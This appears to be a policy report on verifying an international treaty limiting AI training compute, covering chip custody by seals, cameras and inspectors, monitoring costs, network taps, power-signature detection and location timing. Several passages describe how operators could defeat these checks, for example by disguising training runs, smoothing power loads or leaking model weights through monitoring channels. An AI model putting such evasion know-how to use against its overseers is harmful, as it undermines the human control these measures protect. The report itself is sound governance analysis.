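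Easy excuses weaken deterrence. Cankaya's condition for deterring a violation is that the likelihood of detection times the penalty for getting caught must exceed the expected gain. If inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations but can prove intent in only a fifth of those, a cheat faces an 18 per cent chance of punishment. The penalty would have to be five times as large to deter as well as if every detected violation were punished. Cankaya also notes that a state can secretly rehearse attacks on copies of the monitoring equipment. It could use the rehearsals to choose an attack that looks like an ordinary fault if it fails.

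Cankaya therefore wants tests to identify the usual false alarms and their causes before a system enters service, and wants the two sides to agree by then on a procedure for handling anomalies. At each stage, the two sides would disclose and investigate more, until they could attribute the anomaly to technical error or malice. Cankaya leaves the details of the procedure open and asks experts what they could adapt from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

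For a rack of chips, such a procedure might begin with the operator reporting a fault within an hour and handing over the surviving records. If the records didn't explain the fault, inspectors would test the affected accelerators within a day, and the operator would keep them switched off until then. A laboratory acceptable to both sides would then examine the failed device while inspectors checked the rest of the row. If doubts remained after, say, a week, inspectors could interview staff and re-verify the whole site. These time limits are only illustrative, but real ones would need to be short enough for inspectors to stop a forbidden training run.

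Cankaya's requirement that the procedure always end in a finding of error or malice is hard to meet, because sometimes the evidence won't settle the question and a deadline would force inspectors to guess. The IAEA avoids guessing in Iran. In January 2026 it told the Iranian government that, without reports and access, it would not be able to conclude that no diversion had taken place. That is a serious statement, but it doesn't require proof that Iran has diverted anything. A chip inspectorate could likewise have a third possible finding, "unresolved", with fixed consequences such as a full recount, a second seal on every rack and closer monitoring for a year. Cheats would then gain less from a good excuse, and honest operators would be inconvenienced without being accused.

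None of this would help much if a state refused to take part. When North Korea cut the seals in 2002, the breach was obviously deliberate. The procedure should therefore treat refusal as a separate stage, with a deadline of days and a response that the other states have already agreed on. A quarterly schedule, like that of the IAEA board's regular meetings on Iran, would be too slow, because a thousand missing accelerators could complete seven forbidden training runs before the next meeting.

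## Could rival states trust, accept and afford the monitoring?

Inspectors can investigate a broken seal only if they trust their other evidence and the state hosting the data centre lets them collect it. The inspectorate will worry that the host has altered the cameras and seals, while the host will worry that someone is using them to spy. Reassuring one side tends to alarm the other. For example, inspectors would like a camera that nobody in the host country has ever opened, but the host would like to take the camera apart before allowing it near its best AI models.

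### How each side checks the equipment

Equipment authentication is how an inspectorate checks that its equipment and data are genuine. The inspectorate supervises the manufacture of its devices, ships them under seal, tests them after installation and occasionally takes one back to a laboratory. IAEA cameras and electronic seals also sign their data. But a camera will still sign its images if someone fixes a photograph of an empty aisle in front of the lens, so inspectors have to check the camera's surroundings as well as its electronics.

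The host carries out its own checks, which arms-control specialists call certification. Its engineers look for hidden transmitters, unexplained memory chips and software that does more than the inspectorate declared. Baker lists precautions hosts have taken under nuclear agreements, including examining inspectors' equipment when it enters the country and escorting inspectors throughout their visits.

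However, a host that has examined a camera in its own workshop could have tampered with it. The inspectorate could avoid this by delivering spare cameras for the host to dismantle and keep. The example data hall needs about 140 cameras, so the inspectorate could deliver 154 and let the host pick 14 at random to take apart. If 15 of the 154 contained a bug, the host would have a 78 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If only one did, the chance would be 9 per cent, so random selection works poorly against a single doctored camera, though it works well against a flaw in the whole design.

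It also leaves the host with 14 cameras to practise on. Cankaya has warned that states could rehearse attacks on copies of the equipment, so the design would have to stay secure even if the host knew everything about it except the keys.

With joint use, several parties rely on the same device. The IAEA and Euratom share some equipment in European nuclear plants, and each draws its own conclusions from the data. In a data hall, the operator could receive a copy of the pictures to guard against ordinary theft. The camera would have to sign each picture before it was copied, or whoever maintained the shared cable could edit it undetected. The operator would also learn from the pictures exactly what each camera can't see.

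Managed access lets inspectors enter a site without seeing everything in it. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access than ordinary safeguards do, lets a state request managed access for reasons such as protecting commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still reach a credible conclusion. The host may cover equipment, switch off screens or agree on a route through the building. Baker describes how hosts under New START opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their design.

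An information barrier protects secrets during a measurement. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure plutonium from weapons and show only a green or red light, but they never put it into service. Inspectors have more difficulty checking that a device works when it reveals less.

### Cameras next to model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so they may be worth more than the chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how a careful host would guard them. The draft standard is meant to stop operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would put the weights on a network without outside connections, in shielded racks, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. Only people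 with the highest of five clearance levels could enter the protected areas without an escort.

An inspector from a rival state would never get that clearance, and such a host would want to keep out a camera with a live connection abroad. But custody checks require pictures of trays and seals, and inspectors never need to see the weights. The guarded doors and access records would even help inspectors if they could check that the records were genuine. The table lists some possible compromises, which nobody seems to have tried in a working AI data centre.

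| What inspectors want to do | What the host fears | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Watch an aisle | The camera picks up screens, conversations or radio signals | Cameras have no microphone or radio, and screens face away from them |
| Run a test job on a tray | The job copies leftover data or installs malicious software | The host wipes and disconnects the tray; both sides approve the program, and inspectors choose only the inputs |
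| Check a tray that is leaving | Its drives hold customer data | The host removes and destroys the drives while inspectors watch |
| Check the cables between racks | A rival learns how the cluster works | Inspectors compare the cables with the declaration on site and report only whether they match |
| Send records out of the building | Someone hides stolen data in them | The host limits the outgoing connection, and most pictures stay on site |

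Limiting the number of pictures sent out of the building would make it much slower to steal a model through the cameras. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or one terabyte in total, and each picture takes up 200 kilobytes. The hall's 400,000 pictures a day amount to 80 gigabytes, so a spy who could replace all of them with stolen data could send out the whole model in less than two weeks. If inspectors reviewed the pictures inside the building and sent out only the 84 a day that software might flag, the theft would take about 160 years. The limit would not protect small secrets, because an encryption key or a description of a new training method could fit into a single picture.

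States have long feared that nuclear inspectors would engage in industrial espionage. Baker cites a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated case of anyone disclosing safeguards information since 1970. That is somewhat reassuring, but the IAEA was reporting on itself, and a competent spy might not leave enough evidence to substantiate a case. A thief could run a stolen AI model the same day, whereas turning a stolen centrifuge design into a working plant would take years. AI companies will probably want stricter protection than nuclear operators accepted.

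Attitudes to monitoring can change, though. One of the precautions Baker lists is preventing video cameras from transmitting live pictures, but in 2023 the IAEA used remote data transmission to monitor 165 facilities.

### Aarne's proposal

Operators might install some of this monitoring for commercial reasons. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) starts from attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. Many processors and network chips already support this. Confidential computing extends attestation by also proving what code is running in a protected part of the chip.

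Aarne wants to extend this patchwork of tools to the entire data centre and combine it with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that third parties could check. An operator could then prove, for example, a model's general architecture without revealing its weights. Customers and regulators might want such proof even without a treaty. Aarne thinks the proposal still needs research and, just as importantly, precise standards, because governments can't require or negotiate over something undefined.

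Combining cameras with attestation suits custody well. A replica without the right keys would fail attestation even if it looked like a working tray on camera. Cameras could show someone carrying a tray into another room, which attestation alone wouldn't reveal. They would also help protect the chips, since Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips do not claim that their security features withstand physical attacks.

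The main difficulty between rival states would be trusting the cryptographic keys used to show that a chip is genuine. Nvidia is an American company, so China would have to believe that no US agency could obtain Nvidia's keys and make a fake chip look real. The United States would need the same assurance about Chinese chips. An inspectorate should therefore keep some physical tests, such as a timed computing job, that don't depend on the manufacturer's honesty.

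### G42's plan in the United Arab Emirates

The nearest real example seems to be in the United Arab Emirates, where the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 announced a plan in February 2026 to monitor the US-made chips in its data centres. G42 wanted to ease American fears that Gulf states could become a back door for China, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026).

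G42 describes a "Common Operating Picture" that would continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The company also wants to use cryptography to track computing work down to individual tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The chips would operate in a Regulated Technology Environment, G42's name for a set of security rules that includes access controls, staff screening and continuous logging. Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, says in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that organisations using such an environment will undergo regular audits.

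Only part of the plan was fully running in late 2026. In April the US State Department described the Regulated Technology Environment as "already operational", but said G42 and its US partners were still exploring the common operating picture (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026). The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, published after July, calls it a pilot.

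G42 is also building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported in December that the first two buildings, totalling 200 megawatts, were complete and about to be commissioned. That is enough to power almost 1,700 GB200 racks, before allowing for cooling, so the first phase is roughly the size of the example data hall. The full campus would be 25 times as large. It isn't clear how much of the campus G42's system will cover. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, spoke of clusters that G42 uses and owns, which may exclude those of its American partners.

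It is also unclear who will see the data. The embassy mentions "US partners", which could mean companies, the government or both. Helberg says the system could give American policymakers total transparency. G42 promises only "structured engagement channels" with regulators. None of them mentions an international body or says whether US officials may examine the monitoring equipment itself.

G42's access to chips does not formally depend on the system. Helberg calls the system voluntary. The July 2026 rule lets G42 and its cloud company, Core42, receive advanced chips without a licence, and it doesn't mention the system. That permission expires on 6 April 2027, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The two companies must become US companies by then or apply for new approval.

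Even if G42 completes the system, it will reassure a supplier but won't provide mutual inspection, since the Emiratis don't get to inspect American data centres. G42 has a good reason to cooperate because it wants more chips, and the United States can stop selling them if it doesn't like what it sees. That pressure would weaken if G42 had all the chips it needed or found another supplier. The system is also meant to keep out unauthorised users, so it wouldn't stop an authorised one from training as large a model as it liked.

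Under mutual inspection between the United States and China, each country would host the other's inspectors and be subject to any intrusive rule it proposed itself. Neither could rely on the operator to run the monitoring, as G42 would here, because operators can supply misleading evidence, such as the replica servers in the Supermicro case.

The UAE already accepts stricter monitoring at its nuclear reactors, where a treaty obliges it to admit international inspectors. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved the routine use of remote data transmission there.

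### How many inspectors would it take?

In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and carried out 3,136 field verifications, which took 14,302 days in the field, an average of 4.6 days each. It had 848 safeguards staff and a regular safeguards budget of €162 million, plus €28 million in extra contributions. The IAEA reported a similar amount of fieldwork for 2024, with more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, and expects its workload to keep growing.

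The world has many more AI chips than the IAEA has items to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million chips by the research organisation Epoch AI. At 72 chips to a rack, these would fill about 280,000 racks, or 200 halls like the one in the example. The table assumes one seal on each rack, 140 cameras in each hall and the 30-person gate team described earlier, with each member working 220 days a year.

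| | IAEA in 2023 | One hall with 100,800 chips | 20.2 million chips in 200 halls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | 26,000 | 1,400 | 280,000 |
| Cameras | 1,376 | 140 | 28,000 |
| Days on site a year | 14,302 | 6,600 | 1.3 million |
| Staff | 848, including headquarters | 30 on site | 6,000 on site |

The number of days differs most because nuclear inspectors visit for a few days, while the gate team is always on site. Monitoring two halls would take almost as many days as the IAEA spent in the field worldwide.

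The cost looks manageable. The IAEA spends about €224,000 a year on safeguards per member of staff, including equipment and laboratories. At that rate, 6,000 people would cost €1.3 billion a year, about seven times what the IAEA spends on safeguards. But the 30 inspectors at each hall would cost only €6.7 million a year, and the racks they monitored would have cost $5.6 billion, so operators could pay for the inspectors with little effect on their budgets.

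Without gate teams, five inspectors per hall could handle the repairs. This would take 1,000 people and about €220 million a year, close to what the IAEA spends on safeguards.

Costs would be much higher if the chips were spread over smaller sites. With 10,000 chips at each site, monitoring would require about 2,000 gate teams, with a total staff of 60,000, and cost more than €13 billion a year. This is a strong argument for the draft treaty's plan to move small clusters into larger facilities.

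Staffing the monitoring could be harder than funding it. The IAEA's introductory course produced 15 inspectors in the year to June 2024, and at that pace training 6,000 would take 400 years. Monitoring a single difficult country can also take many staff. The IAEA office that verified the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had more than 250 people, most of them borrowed from other parts of the safeguards department.

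The cost also depends on who inspects. If each rival insisted on its own full team at the other's sites, in addition to an international one, the number of inspectors would roughly double.

### What the nuclear record shows

Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, limits on US and Russian weapons, and test bans. In each case, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failures, but weaker earlier systems had some. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under ordinary safeguards without the IAEA noticing. Some of Iraq's secret work took place in buildings next to declared ones, and outsiders discovered how far it had progressed only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA and its members responded by creating the Additional Protocol.

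By contrast, Baker knows of no state that tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a declared facility under comprehensive safeguards, the kind the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. This is encouraging for chip custody, which also covers declared sites. But seals and cameras may have deterred cheating at those facilities, or states may have found it easier to cheat elsewhere.

Cheating elsewhere would be a serious risk with chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, without naming the companies, and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Chips are harder to trace to buildings than to owners, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of them.

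The arms-control treaties provide less evidence for inspections than their good record suggests. Baker found only one accusation of a serious secret violation under the INF Treaty, START and New START. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty entered into force, the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively considers US monitoring adequate in that case, but mostly credits satellites and other national means of monitoring rather than inspectors.

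Baker's review also predates the IAEA's loss of access to Iran's enriched uranium in 2025. That failure was different because everyone knew about it immediately. Seals and cameras can reveal that a state is hiding something, but they can't force it to let inspectors back in.

Baker is cautiously optimistic about verification for AI, provided that researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and that states start with a limited system they can expand later. Nuclear verification also expanded gradually. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union rejected inspections as espionage, so the first US-Soviet arms agreements relied on satellites and other national means. The INF Treaty later introduced inspections for medium-range missiles, and START extended them to long-range missiles. The draft AI treaty's 120-day start-up period would leave little time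 for this gradual approach, so it would help if states began with a few trial sites before they had a treaty.

Some compromises made in nuclear treaties would be dangerous in a treaty on AI chips. START allowed a country to suspend almost all verification in a crisis so that it could disperse its nuclear forces. If an AI treaty had a similar exception, a state could complete a forbidden training run before inspections resumed.

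### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Many people doubt that the IAEA is a suitable model for AI. Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that it may not be the best one. Some common objections apply mainly to a new agency, while others also apply to custody techniques such as seals, cameras and item counting.

Nuclear safeguards deal with physical material, and AI accelerators are physical objects that inspectors can count and seal. A frequent objection is that AI is software, which people can copy and send anywhere. This would be a serious problem for an agency trying to control AI models, but it is less serious for custody of the chips.

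Another objection is that AI has far more ordinary commercial uses than nuclear technology does, so inspectors would be working around customers' data and trade secrets in buildings that companies want to run without interruption. Managed access and quick repair procedures would help, but they would also give a dishonest operator more opportunities to hide things.

There is also no agreed AI equivalent of eight kilograms of plutonium, and whatever number of chips inspectors chose would have to keep falling as algorithms improved. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could still control monitored sites as that number fell, though at a higher cost, because they would monitor each chip individually. That is plausible if every chip is behind a working seal, but inspectors who relied on samples would need many more checks.

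Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first. Satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The draft treaty's limit is 16 H100s. This is a stronger objection to the treaty than to custody, since seals and cameras aren't meant to find secret sites. But custody would matter less if a state had hidden enough other chips.

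Custody techniques don't depend on an international organisation or on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they aren't affected by complaints that such organisations are slow or that the treaty is unequal because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union used their own inspectors to monitor each other's missile factories, without creating an equivalent of the IAEA. Washington and Beijing could do the same at data centres. Other countries would have to trust what the two governments told them, and chips elsewhere would remain unmonitored.

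## What does custody leave unknown about how the chips are used?

The operator of the example hall could be training a forbidden model even if the hall passes every check, with all 100,800 accelerators in their racks, the seals intact, and the cameras recording only ordinary repairs. A training run that used all the accelerators would exceed the draft treaty's limit in less than three hours.

This problem is milder for nuclear inspectors because the material itself limits how it can be used. Low-enriched uranium can't be used in a bomb, and inspectors can measure whether anyone has enriched it further. Even a centrifuge, which can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, makes a product that inspectors can weigh and sample. A chip's product may be a file of model weights, which *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts at about a terabyte for the top open models.

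### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must check that the operator describes its computing jobs truthfully, that those jobs obey the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a large hidden cluster. Custody contributes most to the last task, because chips that stay in their racks can't join a secret cluster. But a cheat will choose whichever task inspectors do worst, so even excellent seals add little if nobody checks what the chips compute.

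Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of evidence. Three are technical, and the other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The human layers could start soonest. It will probably be possible to evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. The analysis concerns thousands of chips running for months, so it may not apply to the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips.

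### Recording what enters and leaves

A network tap copies the data that pass through a cable. In Cankaya's design, the tap sends the inspectorate only a hash, a short code calculated from the data, and the operator keeps the data. If the operator later changed the data, the hash would no longer match. Weeks later, inspectors can pick a random sample of hashes, and the operator must feed the matching data into computers in a guarded room on the site. Those computers check the data and report only whether there is a problem. Inspectors can also recheck old records with better software, so an operator who cheats risks being caught by future detection methods as well as current ones.

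For this to work, custody must guarantee that no cable or radio link bypasses the tap. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) assume that guarantee in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and leave the physical security to others. Inspectors would have to check the enclosure and its cables as well as the chips. They would also have to look for storage drives at the gate, because a technician could carry out a trained model on a drive in a pocket.

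Cankaya and colleagues would put the taps on the links between the data centre and the outside world. This wouldn't stop a secret training run, but would make the result harder to get out. Some data could still leak, hidden in small variations in a model's answers. They estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. The example hall, about half that size, would take almost five. Making the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and they cite recent progress on that.

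Taps could also go around smaller groups of accelerators. Cankaya suggests groups of a few hundred for systems that only answer users, about the size of the eight-rack box described earlier. But even if each were no faster than an H100, the 576 accelerators in such a box could reach the forbidden level in 20 days without sending anything through the tap. To observe training directly, inspectors would need taps on the much faster links between accelerators, and nobody has yet shown that such taps would work at scale.

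No hardware prototype of the Oxford device exists yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much, 100 gigabits per second, and other researchers have built devices that perform part of the job at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

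### Re-running a sample of the work

The computers in the guarded room would repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. To check an answer to a user's question, they would run the declared model on the same question. To check training, they would repeat a short stretch between two saved versions of the model. Cankaya proposes at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party. All the sets would have to produce the same result before releasing it. The inspectorate would also withhold the operator's claimed answer from the fast machine doing the calculation, so that a compromised machine couldn't copy it.

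With random sampling, this check could take little computing. Suppose the operator declares what every accelerator did in each hour of a 30-day month, or 72.6 million chip-hours. A forbidden run on H100s takes about 278,000 chip-hours, so the operator would have to falsify roughly 0.4 per cent of the entries to hide it. If inspectors re-ran 780 chip-hours chosen at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry. One accelerator could do that work in little more than a month. In practice the check would take more computing, because many accelerators share each step of a large training run and inspectors can't easily repeat one accelerator's part alone.

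The calculation also assumes that re-running a job always exposes a false declaration. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake results that pass, so inspectors would need further tests. An operator could also declare that a job took ten hours when it took eight, and use the other two hours for something else. The job would still produce the right answer when inspectors repeated it. To notice the missing two hours, they would have to know how fast the job should run and how many accelerators of which type ran it. Those numbers have to come from custody, and a few undeclared trays in the hall would make them wrong.

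### Power and the chip's own records

Researchers can learn little about a small training run from a hall's total electricity use, so they have started to look at how that use varies over time. During training, accelerators alternate between intense computation and exchanging results, typically about once a second, which makes their power use rise and fall regularly. Power use follows a much less regular pattern when they answer users' questions.

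*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter on a data centre's power supply. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a real accelerator. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that accelerators already report, such as their power, temperature and memory use.

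| | Kimpson and colleagues | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on | Simulated data | One H200 | Nine GPU models |
| Ordinary training | At least 96% of runs detected within five minutes, with 1% false alarms | 97% accuracy from five seconds of data | 98.2% accuracy |
| Hardest disguise | At least 87% of runs detected over a day | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest unfamiliar workloads |
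| What custody must guarantee | All the power passes through the meter, and nothing behind it smooths the load | The probe stays on the right cable | Nobody has altered the chip or its readings |

In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, a run with the best disguise needed roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

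The simulation mostly assumed that one training run used about 90 per cent of the power, and tested disguised runs that used as little as 20 per cent. In the example hall, a thousand accelerators would use only 1 per cent of the power, so one meter for the whole building probably wouldn't detect them. With a meter on each rack, 16 accelerators would use 22 per cent of the rack's power, near the bottom of the tested range. If each rack meter had the same daily false-alarm rate as the day-long test, 0.1 per cent, the hall would have one or two false alarms a day, which inspectors could manage.

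Storage that smooths the load completely would defeat the method, and Kimpson and colleagues don't model it. This is a serious gap because large swings in load cause problems for the electricity grid, so operators already have an innocent reason to smooth them.

Power readings also can't distinguish an approved training run from a forbidden one, so inspectors would still need records of the work the chips did. Ansari warns that the boundary between training and ordinary use may become less useful, because models can become more capable when they run for longer on each problem.

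In principle, the chips could keep those records themselves. Baker and colleagues describe signed certificates stating which code and data produced a model. These would be more precise than outside measurements, and developers have already released a limited version. The certificates depend on secure boot, which is meant to let a chip start only with approved software, so custody must guarantee that nobody has opened the chip or tampered with secure boot. A seal can help, but it can't reveal a weakness built in at the factory.

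Such weaknesses are common. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology of this kind. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion if the chips' security could not be repaired. These risks are a good reason to develop taps and meters as well.

### Timing a chip's reply

A server can also estimate roughly where a chip is by timing the signed reply that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 5 milliseconds after the request came from at most about 500 kilometres away. Extra delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the signal can't be sped up to make the chip seem closer. Inspectors can narrow down the area by using servers in several cities.

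Timing a chip's replies to a server would help a supplier worried about smuggling. Beijing is about 10,000 kilometres from Los Angeles, so a signal needs at least 100 milliseconds to get there and back. If a chip answers a Los Angeles server within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Beijing. But an operator who moved a tray to a secret site 20 kilometres away would add only 0.2 milliseconds, less than the ordinary variation on many networks. The test also locates only the key used to answer the server, not the chip itself.

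Location checks could therefore replace some visits made only to confirm that chips are still in the right country. They could also alert inspectors within hours when a chip stops responding. But they could only supplement seals, cameras and counts, because they can't confirm which building a chip is in, and chips in storage or transit can't respond without power. Rahman and Tajdari add that a regulator needs to know how a chip is being used as well as where it is.

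Timing may be more useful over very short distances. Cankaya suggests placing a device near each server to request random pieces of the data supposedly in the server's memory. The server's own memory can respond in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching the data from another machine takes one or two microseconds. Inspectors could also fill the memory with random data to confirm that it has no room for anything else. Nobody has yet shown that a network timer can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Custody measures would have to keep the timer next to the right server.

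### Monitored sites or hidden chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, and mostly assume that inspectors can control monitored facilities. They combine inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms and re-running, and treat the combination as technically sufficient. If doubts remain, the operator switches off some or all of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they assume these measures work and that they don't examine how rival states would check each other.

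The test results so far don't justify that much confidence. Barnett lists subverted monitoring among the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. States might stop relying on the monitoring just because they thought a rival could probably defeat it. They could then demand to see everything the chips were running or, as a last resort, have the chips switched off. Shutdown is a dependable fallback only if it comes before the violation, because a hall that can complete a forbidden run in less than three hours could finish before anyone reached the switch. Deleting the model afterwards might not help, since other states may be unable to confirm that no copies remain.

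According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs an unusually large cooling plant for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. If a state deliberately conceals its chips, outsiders can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. However, the estimate that satellites can find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

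A monitoring failure at a large known site could do more damage per day than a hidden cluster. If the example hall escaped monitoring for one day, its operator could do as much forbidden computing as a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could do in ten days. But the hidden cluster might run for years, whereas inspectors would know where to go to fix the problem in the hall. Barnett classes subverted monitoring as reversible and losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore seem right that losing track of chips is harder to repair, but too confident that inspectors have solved the problem of monitoring known sites.

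### Training across small clusters

Hidden chips could be spread across several sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training on separate clusters, each small enough to escape registration under the draft treaty, linked only by ordinary internet connections. The simulation suggests that a well-funded developer could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations this way within two years. The method generally becomes less efficient as the number of clusters grows, so very large models would be much more expensive to train.

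The draft treaty's definition covers clusters that work together over a network, so such a run would be illegal. But inspectors would have to find several unremarkable server rooms and show that they were working on the same run. Rahman notes that even after finding one, a regulator might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger run.

Rahman recommends whistleblower programmes, chip tracking, forensic accounting and limits on a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. Barnett suggests lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled operator might disguise it. If the limit fell from 16 H100-equivalents to eight, a single tray from an NVL72 rack would exceed it, and inspectors would have many more small sites to visit.

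Better algorithms would increase the pressure to go lower still. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the top of that range, work that took 960 chips at the start of a year could be done with 16 by the end.

Tracking individual chips from the factory would help more than repeatedly lowering the limit for clusters. If every new accelerator had to go to a declared site, however small the order, a developer couldn't assemble dozens of small clusters from new chips without someone breaking the chain of custody. Tracking from the factory wouldn't cover accelerators that people already own.
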